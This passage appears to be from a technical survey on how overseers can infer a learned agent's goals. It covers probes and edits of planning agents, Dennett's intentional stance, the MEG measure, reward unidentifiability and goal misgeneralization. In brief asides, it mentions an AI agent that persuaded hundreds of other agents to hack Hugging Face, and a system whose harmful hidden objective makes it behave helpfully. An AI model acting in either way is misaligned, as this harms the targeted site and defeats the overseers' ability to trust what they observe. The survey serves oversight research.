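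The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, tend to form connected paths from boxes to targets. The predictions often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow, but later steps nearly always correct them.

### How the plan takes shape

Because the memory changes with every tick, the researchers could see a plan develop. Several paths extended at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Planning researchers call this bidirectional search, and it is efficient because two short searches that meet in the middle examine fewer states than one long search.

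Some plans changed before the agent had acted on them. In one level, the first plan took a box down through a corridor to the nearest target. This route was short but impossible, because the agent would have been in the corridor behind the box and could not have got round to push it sideways. Over the next few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues treat such cases as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. These are selected examples in levels the researchers designed, so they are weaker evidence than the probe scores.

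In a more systematic test on 1,000 levels, the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks. Among copies of the network saved during training, those that benefited most from extra waiting time also had the memory that the probes could read best.

### Changing the plan

A probe shows that the memory contains information about future moves, but not that the agent uses it. To test this, Bush and colleagues edited the memory while the agent played. The weights $w_k$ point in the direction that makes the probe more confident of label $k$, so they added them to the memory at a chosen square:

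$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the vector for "never" on the squares of the short route, and the vector for the direction leading along the long route on that route's first square. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The routes were for the agent in one set of levels and for a box in the other. For comparison, the researchers repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

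| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits to the agent's route nearly always worked. Random vectors also worked about 30% of the time in most tests, with wide variation from one set to the next, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The gap between the edits and random vectors is smallest for boxes in layer 1, so the evidence there is weaker. In the examples Bush and colleagues drew, the edit also changed the arrows on squares they had not touched, as expected if the network had formed a new plan around the edit.

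### Plans fifty steps long

At about the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied their own DRC in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, using standard levels too hard to solve greedily. Their box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

Their edits were gentler. Instead of adding the whole vector $p$ to the activations $h$, they moved the activations only as far as necessary for the probe's score to reach a chosen level $\alpha$:

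$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h)$$

They then counted how often the agent's next action changed to match. In the last column of the table, a case counts as a success if they could induce at least one alternative action, excluding moves that would obviously ruin the level.

| What the probe predicts | Probe's F1-score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
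|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 0.86 | 49% | 83% |
| Direction of agent moves | 0.72 | 7% | 21% |
| Next box | 0.74 | 6% | 15% |
| Next target | 0.54 | 5% | 13% |

The second and third probes decoded information from the agent's memory fairly well, yet editing that information hardly affected the agent. A high probe score is therefore a poor guide to what the agent uses. Editing the next target, the closest thing in the table to an immediate goal, had the weakest effect.

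The same study explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score by 0.1 points. A goal recogniser would treat these steps as wasted moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan in the agent's memory improved faster during the circles than at other times. When they made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent was circling to gain time for planning, which the overseer could hardly have learned from its path alone.

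### Path channels

Probes summarise a network's memory without showing how it works. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, directly inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers. Each channel holds one number for every square of the board, and many could be read without a probe. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will go right. The researchers labelled 59 channels as path channels, which hold the planned moves of the boxes and the agent. Another 16 mark the next action or the positions of objects, and the remaining 21 had no clear meaning.

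To check the labels, the researchers erased the information that chosen channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing all the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 58%, while erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 11%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing path channels also steered the agent better than editing through probes had. For the agent's own moves, the success rate was 53%, up from 21% with probes.

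The network builds paths in the channels by updating each square with kernels, small grids of weights that combine the values of neighbouring squares. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board. Some of them extend paths. If the box-right channel is active on one square, a kernel activates it on the square to the right, because that is where the box will be after the push. Another kernel works backward from the target. A box that reaches the target from the left must have been on the square to its left, so the kernel activates box-right there.

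Other kernels extend paths around corners, but their weights are smaller, so paths continue straight where possible. Walls and targets produce negative values that stop a path from extending past them. When two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

The negative values also let the network backtrack. In one level, a path growing backward from the target went straight through a junction, hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. The negative value at the second wall spread back along the path to the junction and weakened that branch. The other branch then grew until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network tried to complete its path through the wall.

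This account comes from the weights as well as from examples, so it supports predictions about new situations. The researchers predicted that stronger extension kernels would sustain longer paths. When they multiplied the kernels by 1.4, the agent solved a level 40 squares wide, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (counting the outer wall). They also found the same mechanisms in four other separately trained networks.

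The kernels amount to part of a model of how boxes move, which the agent learned without being trained to predict anything about them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect something like this. It shows that one can recover the rules of an environment from an agent's policy, given its goals, if its performance on them stays within a known distance of the best possible. Recovering the rules completely requires the best policy for several goals, but the Sokoban agent has only one goal.

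### A plan is not yet a goal

An overseer can see from the arrows in the DRC's memory where a box is going, but not why the agent is moving it there. The same arrows would fit an agent trying to put boxes on targets, finish levels, or put boxes on squares of a certain colour, even though the reason seems obvious to people who know the rules of Sokoban and see that the arrows end at targets. The three goals would lead to different behaviour only in levels unlike those in training.

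The researchers also couldn't train a probe for the goal, because a classifier needs examples of different answers and the Sokoban agent has the same goal in every level. A probe could be trained on the warehouse robot if the robot sometimes went to the charger and sometimes to the shelf, but not if it always went to the charger.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels also reflect what the agent values. Positive values start at the targets, negative ones start at obstacles, and both spread along the paths, much as an estimate of future reward would. The trained objective subtracts 0.1 points per step, so a longer path should have a lower value, but the values in the channels don't fall with length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because it is the first to connect the box to a target. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

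They conclude that the DRC is a harmless example of a mesa-optimiser, an AI system that has learned to pursue a goal through reasoning of its own. The evidence that it reasons is strong, but its goal is harder to locate. Eight channels mark the positions of objects, mostly targets, but marking the targets does not by itself give the network the goal of filling them. The targets matter because the network's weights start paths there. If a goal is only an observer's best description of behaviour, there is no reason to expect it to be stored anywhere else.

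### Redirecting a maze-solving agent

Mini and colleagues looked for goals more directly, in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area in the top-right corner. In new mazes where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards that corner.

The choice was partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated, always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point of separation, was right 82.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has several goals and that the surroundings affect which one it pursues.

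About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels, out of 128, that were active around the cheese's location. To test these channels, they replaced their values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the point of separation changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, though not only, by carrying information about the cheese's location.

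The researchers then set one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation. The agent was easier to redirect to places near its usual route to the corner than to places far from that route. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

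Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations. The experiments also fit a more modest claim, that the channels hold the agent's information about where the cheese is. Someone who wants cheese and hears that it is in the next room will go there without changing their goal. In the notation for planning models, the edit may have changed the initial state $I$, not the goal $G$. An edit to the goal would make the agent prefer the corner while it still registered the cheese. The researchers also weakened the agent's pursuit of cheese by subtracting the difference between its activations with and without cheese in the maze, but they found that this often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese.

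Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour. Most of the agents then had a second object as the goal in a later stage of training. Brown and Young gave each trained agent pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. One score per object was enough to predict the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage persisted through the second.

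Brown and Young also predict such preferences from an agent's training history, using a few variables that change during a simulated version of the training. They fit the method to behaviour and do not look for the variables in the network. For an overseer who knows how an agent was trained, this may be an easier way to anticipate its goals than examining thousands of activations. It has the opposite weakness to the maze study, since it predicts what agents will prefer but does not identify anything inside them that an overseer could monitor.

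### How far probes and edits can be trusted

A probe can detect only the concepts that a researcher chooses to look for. Bush and colleagues chose concepts that suited Sokoban, but with an unsuitable choice they could have missed the plan completely. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides a test of how much this choice matters. Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans, without showing them the earlier results or allowing web access. On average, the teams recovered 76% of the original findings. They did well at choosing concepts to probe and less well at interventions, and they missed the bidirectional search. Other AI research systems recovered between 6% and 19%, partly because they settled early on unsuitable things to probe.

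People other than their inventors could therefore find these concepts. But the question already mentioned plans, and the AI models' training data may have included the 2025 paper. An overseer examining an unfamiliar agent would first have to decide whether to look for plans.

A network may not use the information that a probe reads from it. The standard response to this objection is to intervene on the network, as all these studies did, but the results sometimes support the objection. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used another method to find features because earlier researchers had struggled to intervene on those found by linear probes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes could read the state of the task in a language-model agent, but that edits to single layers did not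 easily steer the agent.

A successful intervention can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that an edit may put a network into a state that would never occur naturally. Normally inactive parts of the network may then respond in a way that looks like confirmation. The Sokoban edits carry some of this risk, since strong ones could make the agent act at random. The path-channel study is less exposed because its account of the kernels comes from reading unaltered weights.

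The environments are also small. The DRC's memory is laid out like its board, so its plan can be drawn as a map, but few other agents have a structure this easy to interpret. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but did not settle whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

Chess is a harder test. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, represents future moves and uses them to choose its next move, even without its usual search. The study followed one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

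*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined 8,648 puzzles in which the network's middle layers favoured the winning move but its final output did not. The look-ahead was working normally. Probes could read the player's move after next with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in puzzles the network solved, and edits confirmed that this information still affected the output. But the last layers shifted towards safe play and overrode the result of the look-ahead. When the researchers steered the network away from caution, it solved 72% of these puzzles.

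The network did contain a plan in these positions, and the plan measurably affected the network, but it did not determine the move. An overseer who had read the plan would usually have predicted a sacrifice, but in about two thirds of cases the network made a quiet move instead.

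## Treating a goal as the observer's best description of behaviour

The chess network's plan often did not determine its move, so a goal found inside a network may not be the one its behaviour serves. Some philosophers hold that an agent has a goal if an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has that goal, whether or not the goal can be found inside the agent. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) calls this view interpretationism and admits that it is stark and perhaps counterintuitive.

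### The intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett described three ways to predict the moves of a chess computer. From the physical stance, one works out what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one follows its program and assumes every part will work as designed. From the intentional stance, one assumes the machine wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and works out its most rational move. Dennett thought the best chess computers were already too complex to predict in any other way. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person might treat the computer as a rational opponent during a game and as a physical object when repairing it.

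Dennett set aside the question of whether the computer really has beliefs and desires, since ascribing them leads to the same predictions either way. Ten years later, in *True Believers* (1981), he went further and argued that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

This view seems to attribute goals to too many things. For example, we could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because this description adds no predictive power. We already knew the lectern wouldn't move, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

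He also denies that goals exist only in the observer's mind. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it predicts behaviour successfully is an objective fact. Martians who could predict people from physics alone would still miss what some of their actions have in common. A stockbroker could order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless finger movements, and the market would respond the same way. An observer who ignores what the broker wants has no reason to group those movements together.

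*Real Patterns* (1991) makes this more precise. A pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it. Dennett's example is a row of dots that alternates between ten black and ten white, with a few dots the wrong colour. Writing down the rule and its exceptions takes less space than listing the colour of every dot. In the same way, "it went to the charger, apart from one wrong turn" can replace a long list of the warehouse robot's moves.

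### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They start with a utility function $U$, which says how good each outcome would be. They then model an agent that pursues $U$ imperfectly. For a single decision, the model is

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid a', s]}}$$

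This is the same "soft" rationality that Baker and colleagues used to model how people infer goals. It gives the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility, so it assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. For a sequence of decisions, a similar formula also accounts for later choices.

The score for a policy $\pi$ is the model's advantage over uniform guessing, which gives each of the $|A|$ available actions the same probability:

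$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The average is over what the agent actually does. MEG uses whichever $\beta$ predicts best, whereas in Ramírez and Geffner's method the overseer has to decide how rational the agent is by choosing $\beta$.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each half the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Uniform guessing gives each move a probability of one half, so the score is

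$$0 - \log \tfrac{1}{2} = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

If the mouse moves at random, no model beats guessing, and the score is 0. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model has $\beta = \log 2$ and gives that move a probability of 0.8:

$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 - \log \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.19$$

These scores also connect the measure to Dennett's test for real patterns. A list of left and right turns takes one bit per turn to record, and a score of log 2 means knowing the goal saves that bit. The lectern scores 0 because it has only one possible action, so guessing already predicts it perfectly.

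A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since a model with a negative $\beta$ predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the agent's results are to be an accident, though they note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

A goal recogniser has to choose a goal from its list of candidates, but MEG can be close to 0 for all of them, so the overseer can see when none explains the behaviour.

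### How the answer depends on the candidates

Suppose the warehouse robot must turn left or right at a junction and always turns towards the charger. The table gives its score per turn for two candidate goals.

| Position of the charger | "Reach the charger" | "Go left" |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On the left nine times in ten | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| On the left half the time | 0.69 | 0 |

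When the charger is always on the left, the goals "go left" and "reach the charger" predict the robot's behaviour equally well. When it is on the left nine times in ten, an overseer who considered only "go left" would conclude that the robot was moderately goal-directed, even though it always reaches the charger.

If the overseer has no specific candidate in mind, MacDermott and colleagues search a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score. The class has to exclude some functions to avoid the lectern problem, because any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for a function that rewards exactly what it does. They therefore define utility over outcomes and leave out the actions themselves. For the same reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little.

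The overseer also has to choose which facts the utility function can depend on. If someone tells the robot to go left on half of its trips and right on the others, and it always obeys, it scores 0 for every goal defined by location alone. It scores 0.69 if the goal can also depend on the instruction. Instructions can also come from other AI agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and they adopted it.

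MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world where the agent must cross from one corner to another without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the target area from one square to four and scored the best possible policy for each size. Its score for the actual reward function fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. But when they used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal that included only those squares predicted its moves better than the actual reward function did.

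The search guarantees only a lower bound. With one target square, it found a function that scored 34.3, less than the actual reward's 37.8.

The measure also depends on how the agent makes mistakes. In another test, with an agent that acted at random 10% of the time, the actual reward scored only 2.4, while the best function the search found scored 26.1. This is probably because the soft model makes serious mistakes less likely than minor ones, while a random action is as likely to lead off the cliff as to waste a move.

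### Objections to measuring goals at all

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internals.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern unusual cases. If there is no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one that is wandering about. MEG gives both a score of 0, which they consider ambiguous because every possible behaviour then gets the same score. This is a minor problem, because MacDermott and colleagues say a low score shows a lack of evidence, not necessarily a lack of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard also think such problems could easily be fixed. They mention a method by Everitt and colleagues that first measures what an agent can do and then how fully it uses that ability. This method has since been tried on language models.

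A more serious difficulty is that goals can be specified in endlessly many ways. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, only cheese it can eat today, or just to stave off hunger. The overseer could test some of these possibilities by changing the cheese, but each answer would leave finer distinctions to test.

Similarly, a high MEG score for a goal doesn't show that it is the agent's ultimate goal. Suppose the warehouse robot charges its battery only so that it can deliver parcels tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if charging is the only way the robot's present choices affect the deliveries, it must score at least as high for charging as for delivering.

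Other agents make behaviour even harder to interpret. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What each mouse should do depends on how the other reasons, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The objection is weaker when the other agents behave predictably, because the overseer can then treat them as part of the environment.

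Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent doesn't solve these problems. Different networks might implement the same goal in completely different ways. Part of a goal may also lie outside the agent, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow and has no representation of cheese. To support the first point, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Another classifier, given the networks' weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned.

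This experiment is weak evidence about the probes used on the Sokoban agent. Those probes read a network's activations while it was working, not its raw weights, and classifying data points is not much like pursuing a goal over many steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the same planning mechanisms in several separately trained Sokoban networks, so the variety may be smaller than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest.

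They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could agree and still call the fit objective. In *Real Patterns*, he imagines two people who interpret the same woman differently. Over the years they predict her behaviour about equally well, but they disagree about some momentous decisions, and each dismisses their own failed predictions as noise. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them is right, and that both have found a real pattern. An overseer's choice of candidate goals may likewise be partly arbitrary, even though how well each goal predicts behaviour is objective.

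Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges when agents interact in realistic simulations. Researchers would watch for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without first defining the agents' goals. This would suit settings with many agents, where MEG is hardest to compute. But Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the uses of AI agents keep changing, so a simulation that is realistic now may not remain realistic. An observer would also probably need some idea of what an agent is persisting in to recognise persistence.

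### Two agents that behave alike

Realists hold that a goal is something inside the agent. Dennett says that, on their view, having a belief is like having a viral infection, an internal condition that an outsider can often guess correctly but that doesn't depend on the guess. Goldstein and Levinstein combine the two approaches in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, looking for both internal representations and dispositions to act.

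The realist can point to two warehouse robots that have behaved identically so far, although one tracks the charger and the other tracks the corner where the charger has always stood. This internal difference will make them behave differently once someone moves the charger. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a more worrying case, in which a system with a harmful internal objective behaves helpfully because this serves its objective. Such a system's good behaviour is weak evidence that its goal is good.

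An instrumentalist, who judges talk of goals by its usefulness for prediction, can reply that the two robots do behave differently, since only one would follow the charger to its new place. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that interpretationists and dispositionalists, who define beliefs and desires by tendencies to behave, agree that what counts is how an agent is disposed to act. These dispositions include what it would do in situations that have not arisen. In the cliff experiment, for example, the narrow goal predicted the agent's moves best, but if someone blocked the nearest target squares, an agent pursuing the actual reward would head for the others.

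MEG covers only situations in which someone has observed the agent. MacDermott and colleagues suggest separating true goals from spurious ones by checking which still predict behaviour when the situation changes. However, there are formal limits to what past behaviour can reveal about new environments.

This answer gives the instrumentalist a reason to look inside the agent too, since its internals may show what it would do in untested situations. Dennett adds that complex behaviour limits what the internals could be. A simple thermostat could regulate the water level in a tank if it were attached to different equipment. A heating system that can also recognise shivering people, buy fuel and check for draughts needs much more internal structure, and it would be hard to use for anything else.

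Realists and instrumentalists still disagree about agents that would behave identically in every possible situation but work differently inside. A realist can say that their goals differ, while an instrumentalist will say that they don't. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) takes a position in between. He expects many people to find Dennett's definition too dependent on the interpreter. In his view, if it is useful to describe a system as an agent, that is evidence that the system is one, but it isn't what makes it one.

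### Writing "the agent was trying to X"

Suppose the overseer writes in a log, "The robot was trying to reach the charger." For an instrumentalist, this is a claim about prediction, so the overseer should also record which other goals they considered and in which situations the goal of reaching the charger best predicted the robot's moves. If the charger has always been in the same corner, the overseer should note that "trying to reach the corner" fits equally well. "Trying" also implies that the robot would have found another way if crates had blocked its route, which the overseer can test.

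A realist takes the sentence to mean that something inside the robot represented the charger as its goal and caused the robot to go there. The sentence could be false even if it had correctly described every move so far. The overseer would need evidence from the network, such as an edit that changes the robot's destination without changing its information about where things are. Rajcic and Søgaard would ask the overseer to state the assumptions behind the description, whatever the evidence for it.

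The overseer's view of goals could affect what they log. Suppose a probe indicates that the robot's goal is to reach the shelf, but the robot has gone to the charger on every trip. A realist who trusts the probe might write that the robot is trying to reach the shelf and is going to the charger for some other reason. An instrumentalist would write that the robot is trying to reach the charger, unless it would go to the shelf in some other situation, and would treat the probe's reading as a reason to look for such a situation.

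## Does behaviour determine which goal an agent has?

Realists, instrumentalists and users of goal recognisers all start from an agent's behaviour. If only one goal fits that behaviour, the goal is identifiable, and realists and instrumentalists can record the same goal. If several goals fit, choosing between them requires something other than behaviour.

### Many rewards for one policy

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The same policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy, and all of their methods had to deal with it.

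For a small task, one can describe that set exactly. Let $R$ be a list of rewards, one for each state. The matrix $P_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ holds the same probabilities for an agent that always takes action $a$. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0$$

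The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the expected return from each state under the policy, so the condition means the agent could never gain by taking a different action first.

Any constant reward, including zero in every state, always satisfies this condition. If every square of the warehouse floor pays the robot one point per step for ever, all routes are equally good, including the one it took. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number also doesn't change which routes are best. As Amin and Singh (2016) put it in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an agent shouldn't care whether its reward is in dollars or cents.

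Some reward functions look quite different and still have the same optimal policies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show that one can give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the difference in potential to the reward for each move. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* write the added reward as

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

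Suppose the warehouse robot earns 100 points for reaching the charger, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the shelf's square has a potential of 50 while every other square has 0. Stepping onto the shelf's square then earns 45 points, and stepping off it loses 50. The loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 45 and the visit gains nothing. Staying there forever loses 5 points per step, which also comes to 45 after discounting. The best policy is still to go straight to the charger, although someone reading this reward function might expect the robot to visit the shelf. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that any other kind of change, except positive linear rescaling, can alter the optimal policy in some environment.

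These ambiguities are mostly harmless to an overseer, because the reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The constant reward is an exception, since an agent with nothing to gain could do anything next, but an overseer usually has reason to think that the agent has some goal. Amin and Singh call the ambiguity from constant rewards and rescaling representational. They call ambiguity experimental when two reward functions fit everything seen so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. "Reach the charger" and "reach the top-left corner" are experimentally ambiguous as long as the charger stays in that corner.

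### Agents that may not be rational

So far we have assumed the observer knows that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is its reward function and $p$ is its planner. The planner here is broader than a symbolic planner and includes whatever turns $R$ into a policy, including any biases. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$.

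For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. The table gives four explanations for why a warehouse robot always goes to the charger.

| What the robot values | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| Reaching the charger | Always takes the best action |
| Avoiding the charger | Always takes the worst action |
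| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the reward |
| Doing exactly what it does | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

The second explanation reverses both parts of the first. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

A perfect minimiser of $-R$ therefore behaves exactly like a perfect maximiser of $R$. Moving the charger doesn't help tell them apart, because they act the same way in every layout.

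When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Given a program for $(p, R)$, a few more instructions reverse both signs, so the two pairs are about equally simple. The last two explanations in the table are even simpler, since they add almost nothing to a description of the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the explanation a person would find reasonable is usually more complex than these. A reasonable explanation of human behaviour would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

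An instrumentalist can reply that the first two explanations are the same description in two notations, since no situation could separate them. This reply is good if the overseer only wants to predict the robot. It fails when a machine has to infer what people want in order to help them, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind, because a machine that got the sign wrong would work against people as hard as it could.

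Milder irrationality also makes prediction harder. Suppose the robot stops by a window on every trip to the charger. Under the usual assumption of noisy rationality, a robot that didn't value the window would stop there only by separate accidents. A long series of identical accidents is very improbable, so the observer will conclude that the robot values the window. But training may have left it with a bad habit. The difference matters for prediction because further training would remove a bad habit but would make the robot better at reaching something it valued. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) derives exact conditions, for the standard models, on how wrong the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can be before the inference fails.

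People do judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what agents tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these beliefs. They call them normative assumptions. MacDermott and colleagues made such an assumption when they defined utility over outcomes rather than actions. Their assumption excludes the last explanation in the table.

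### What a list of candidates hides

In the warehouse example, the overseer removes the ambiguity before goal recognition begins by listing only two goals and assuming that the robot prefers shorter routes to them. Ramírez and Geffner's method therefore shows no sign of degeneracy. After the robot moves up, up and left, it gives the charger a probability of 81% and the shelf 19%.

Adding "reach the top-left corner" to the list of goals, with equal priors, lowers the charger's probability from 81% to 45%, although the robot has done nothing different. The corner also gets 45%. It is on the same square as the charger, so every plan has the same cost for both goals and they receive the same likelihood. Further moves in this layout can lower the shelf's probability, but the corner and the charger will always be equally probable.

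The recogniser's 81% is therefore a probability conditional on the true goal being on the list. High accuracy in published tests doesn't remove this condition, because researchers put the true goal on the list when they built those tests. An overseer of a learned agent can't be sure that the list includes the agent's true goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity can affect the agent's training. The standard example, from 2021, is an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. The researchers trained a neural network on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Reach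 the coin" and "go right" therefore fitted the training equally well.

They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, even though the reward function had been correct throughout.

Moving the coin ruled out the coin as the agent's goal, but the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply going right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which favours "go right".

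The same network contained a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. An overseer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall, and would have been wrong about what the agent did next.

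#### More varied training

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, so that going right sometimes earned nothing, greatly reduced the problem, and more variation reduced it further. But such a small change is not always enough, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mouse sometimes still learned to run to the corner when a few mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In Langosco and colleagues' own maze test, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

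Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show why a few informative cases may not be enough. In their game, an agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

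The training games did show that shields were worthless in themselves, because the agent got points for eating apples and never for a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields lost so little reward in a short game that training didn't correct this preference. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Whether training corrects a wrong goal therefore depends on how much reward the agent loses by pursuing it, as well as on whether anything in training could expose it.

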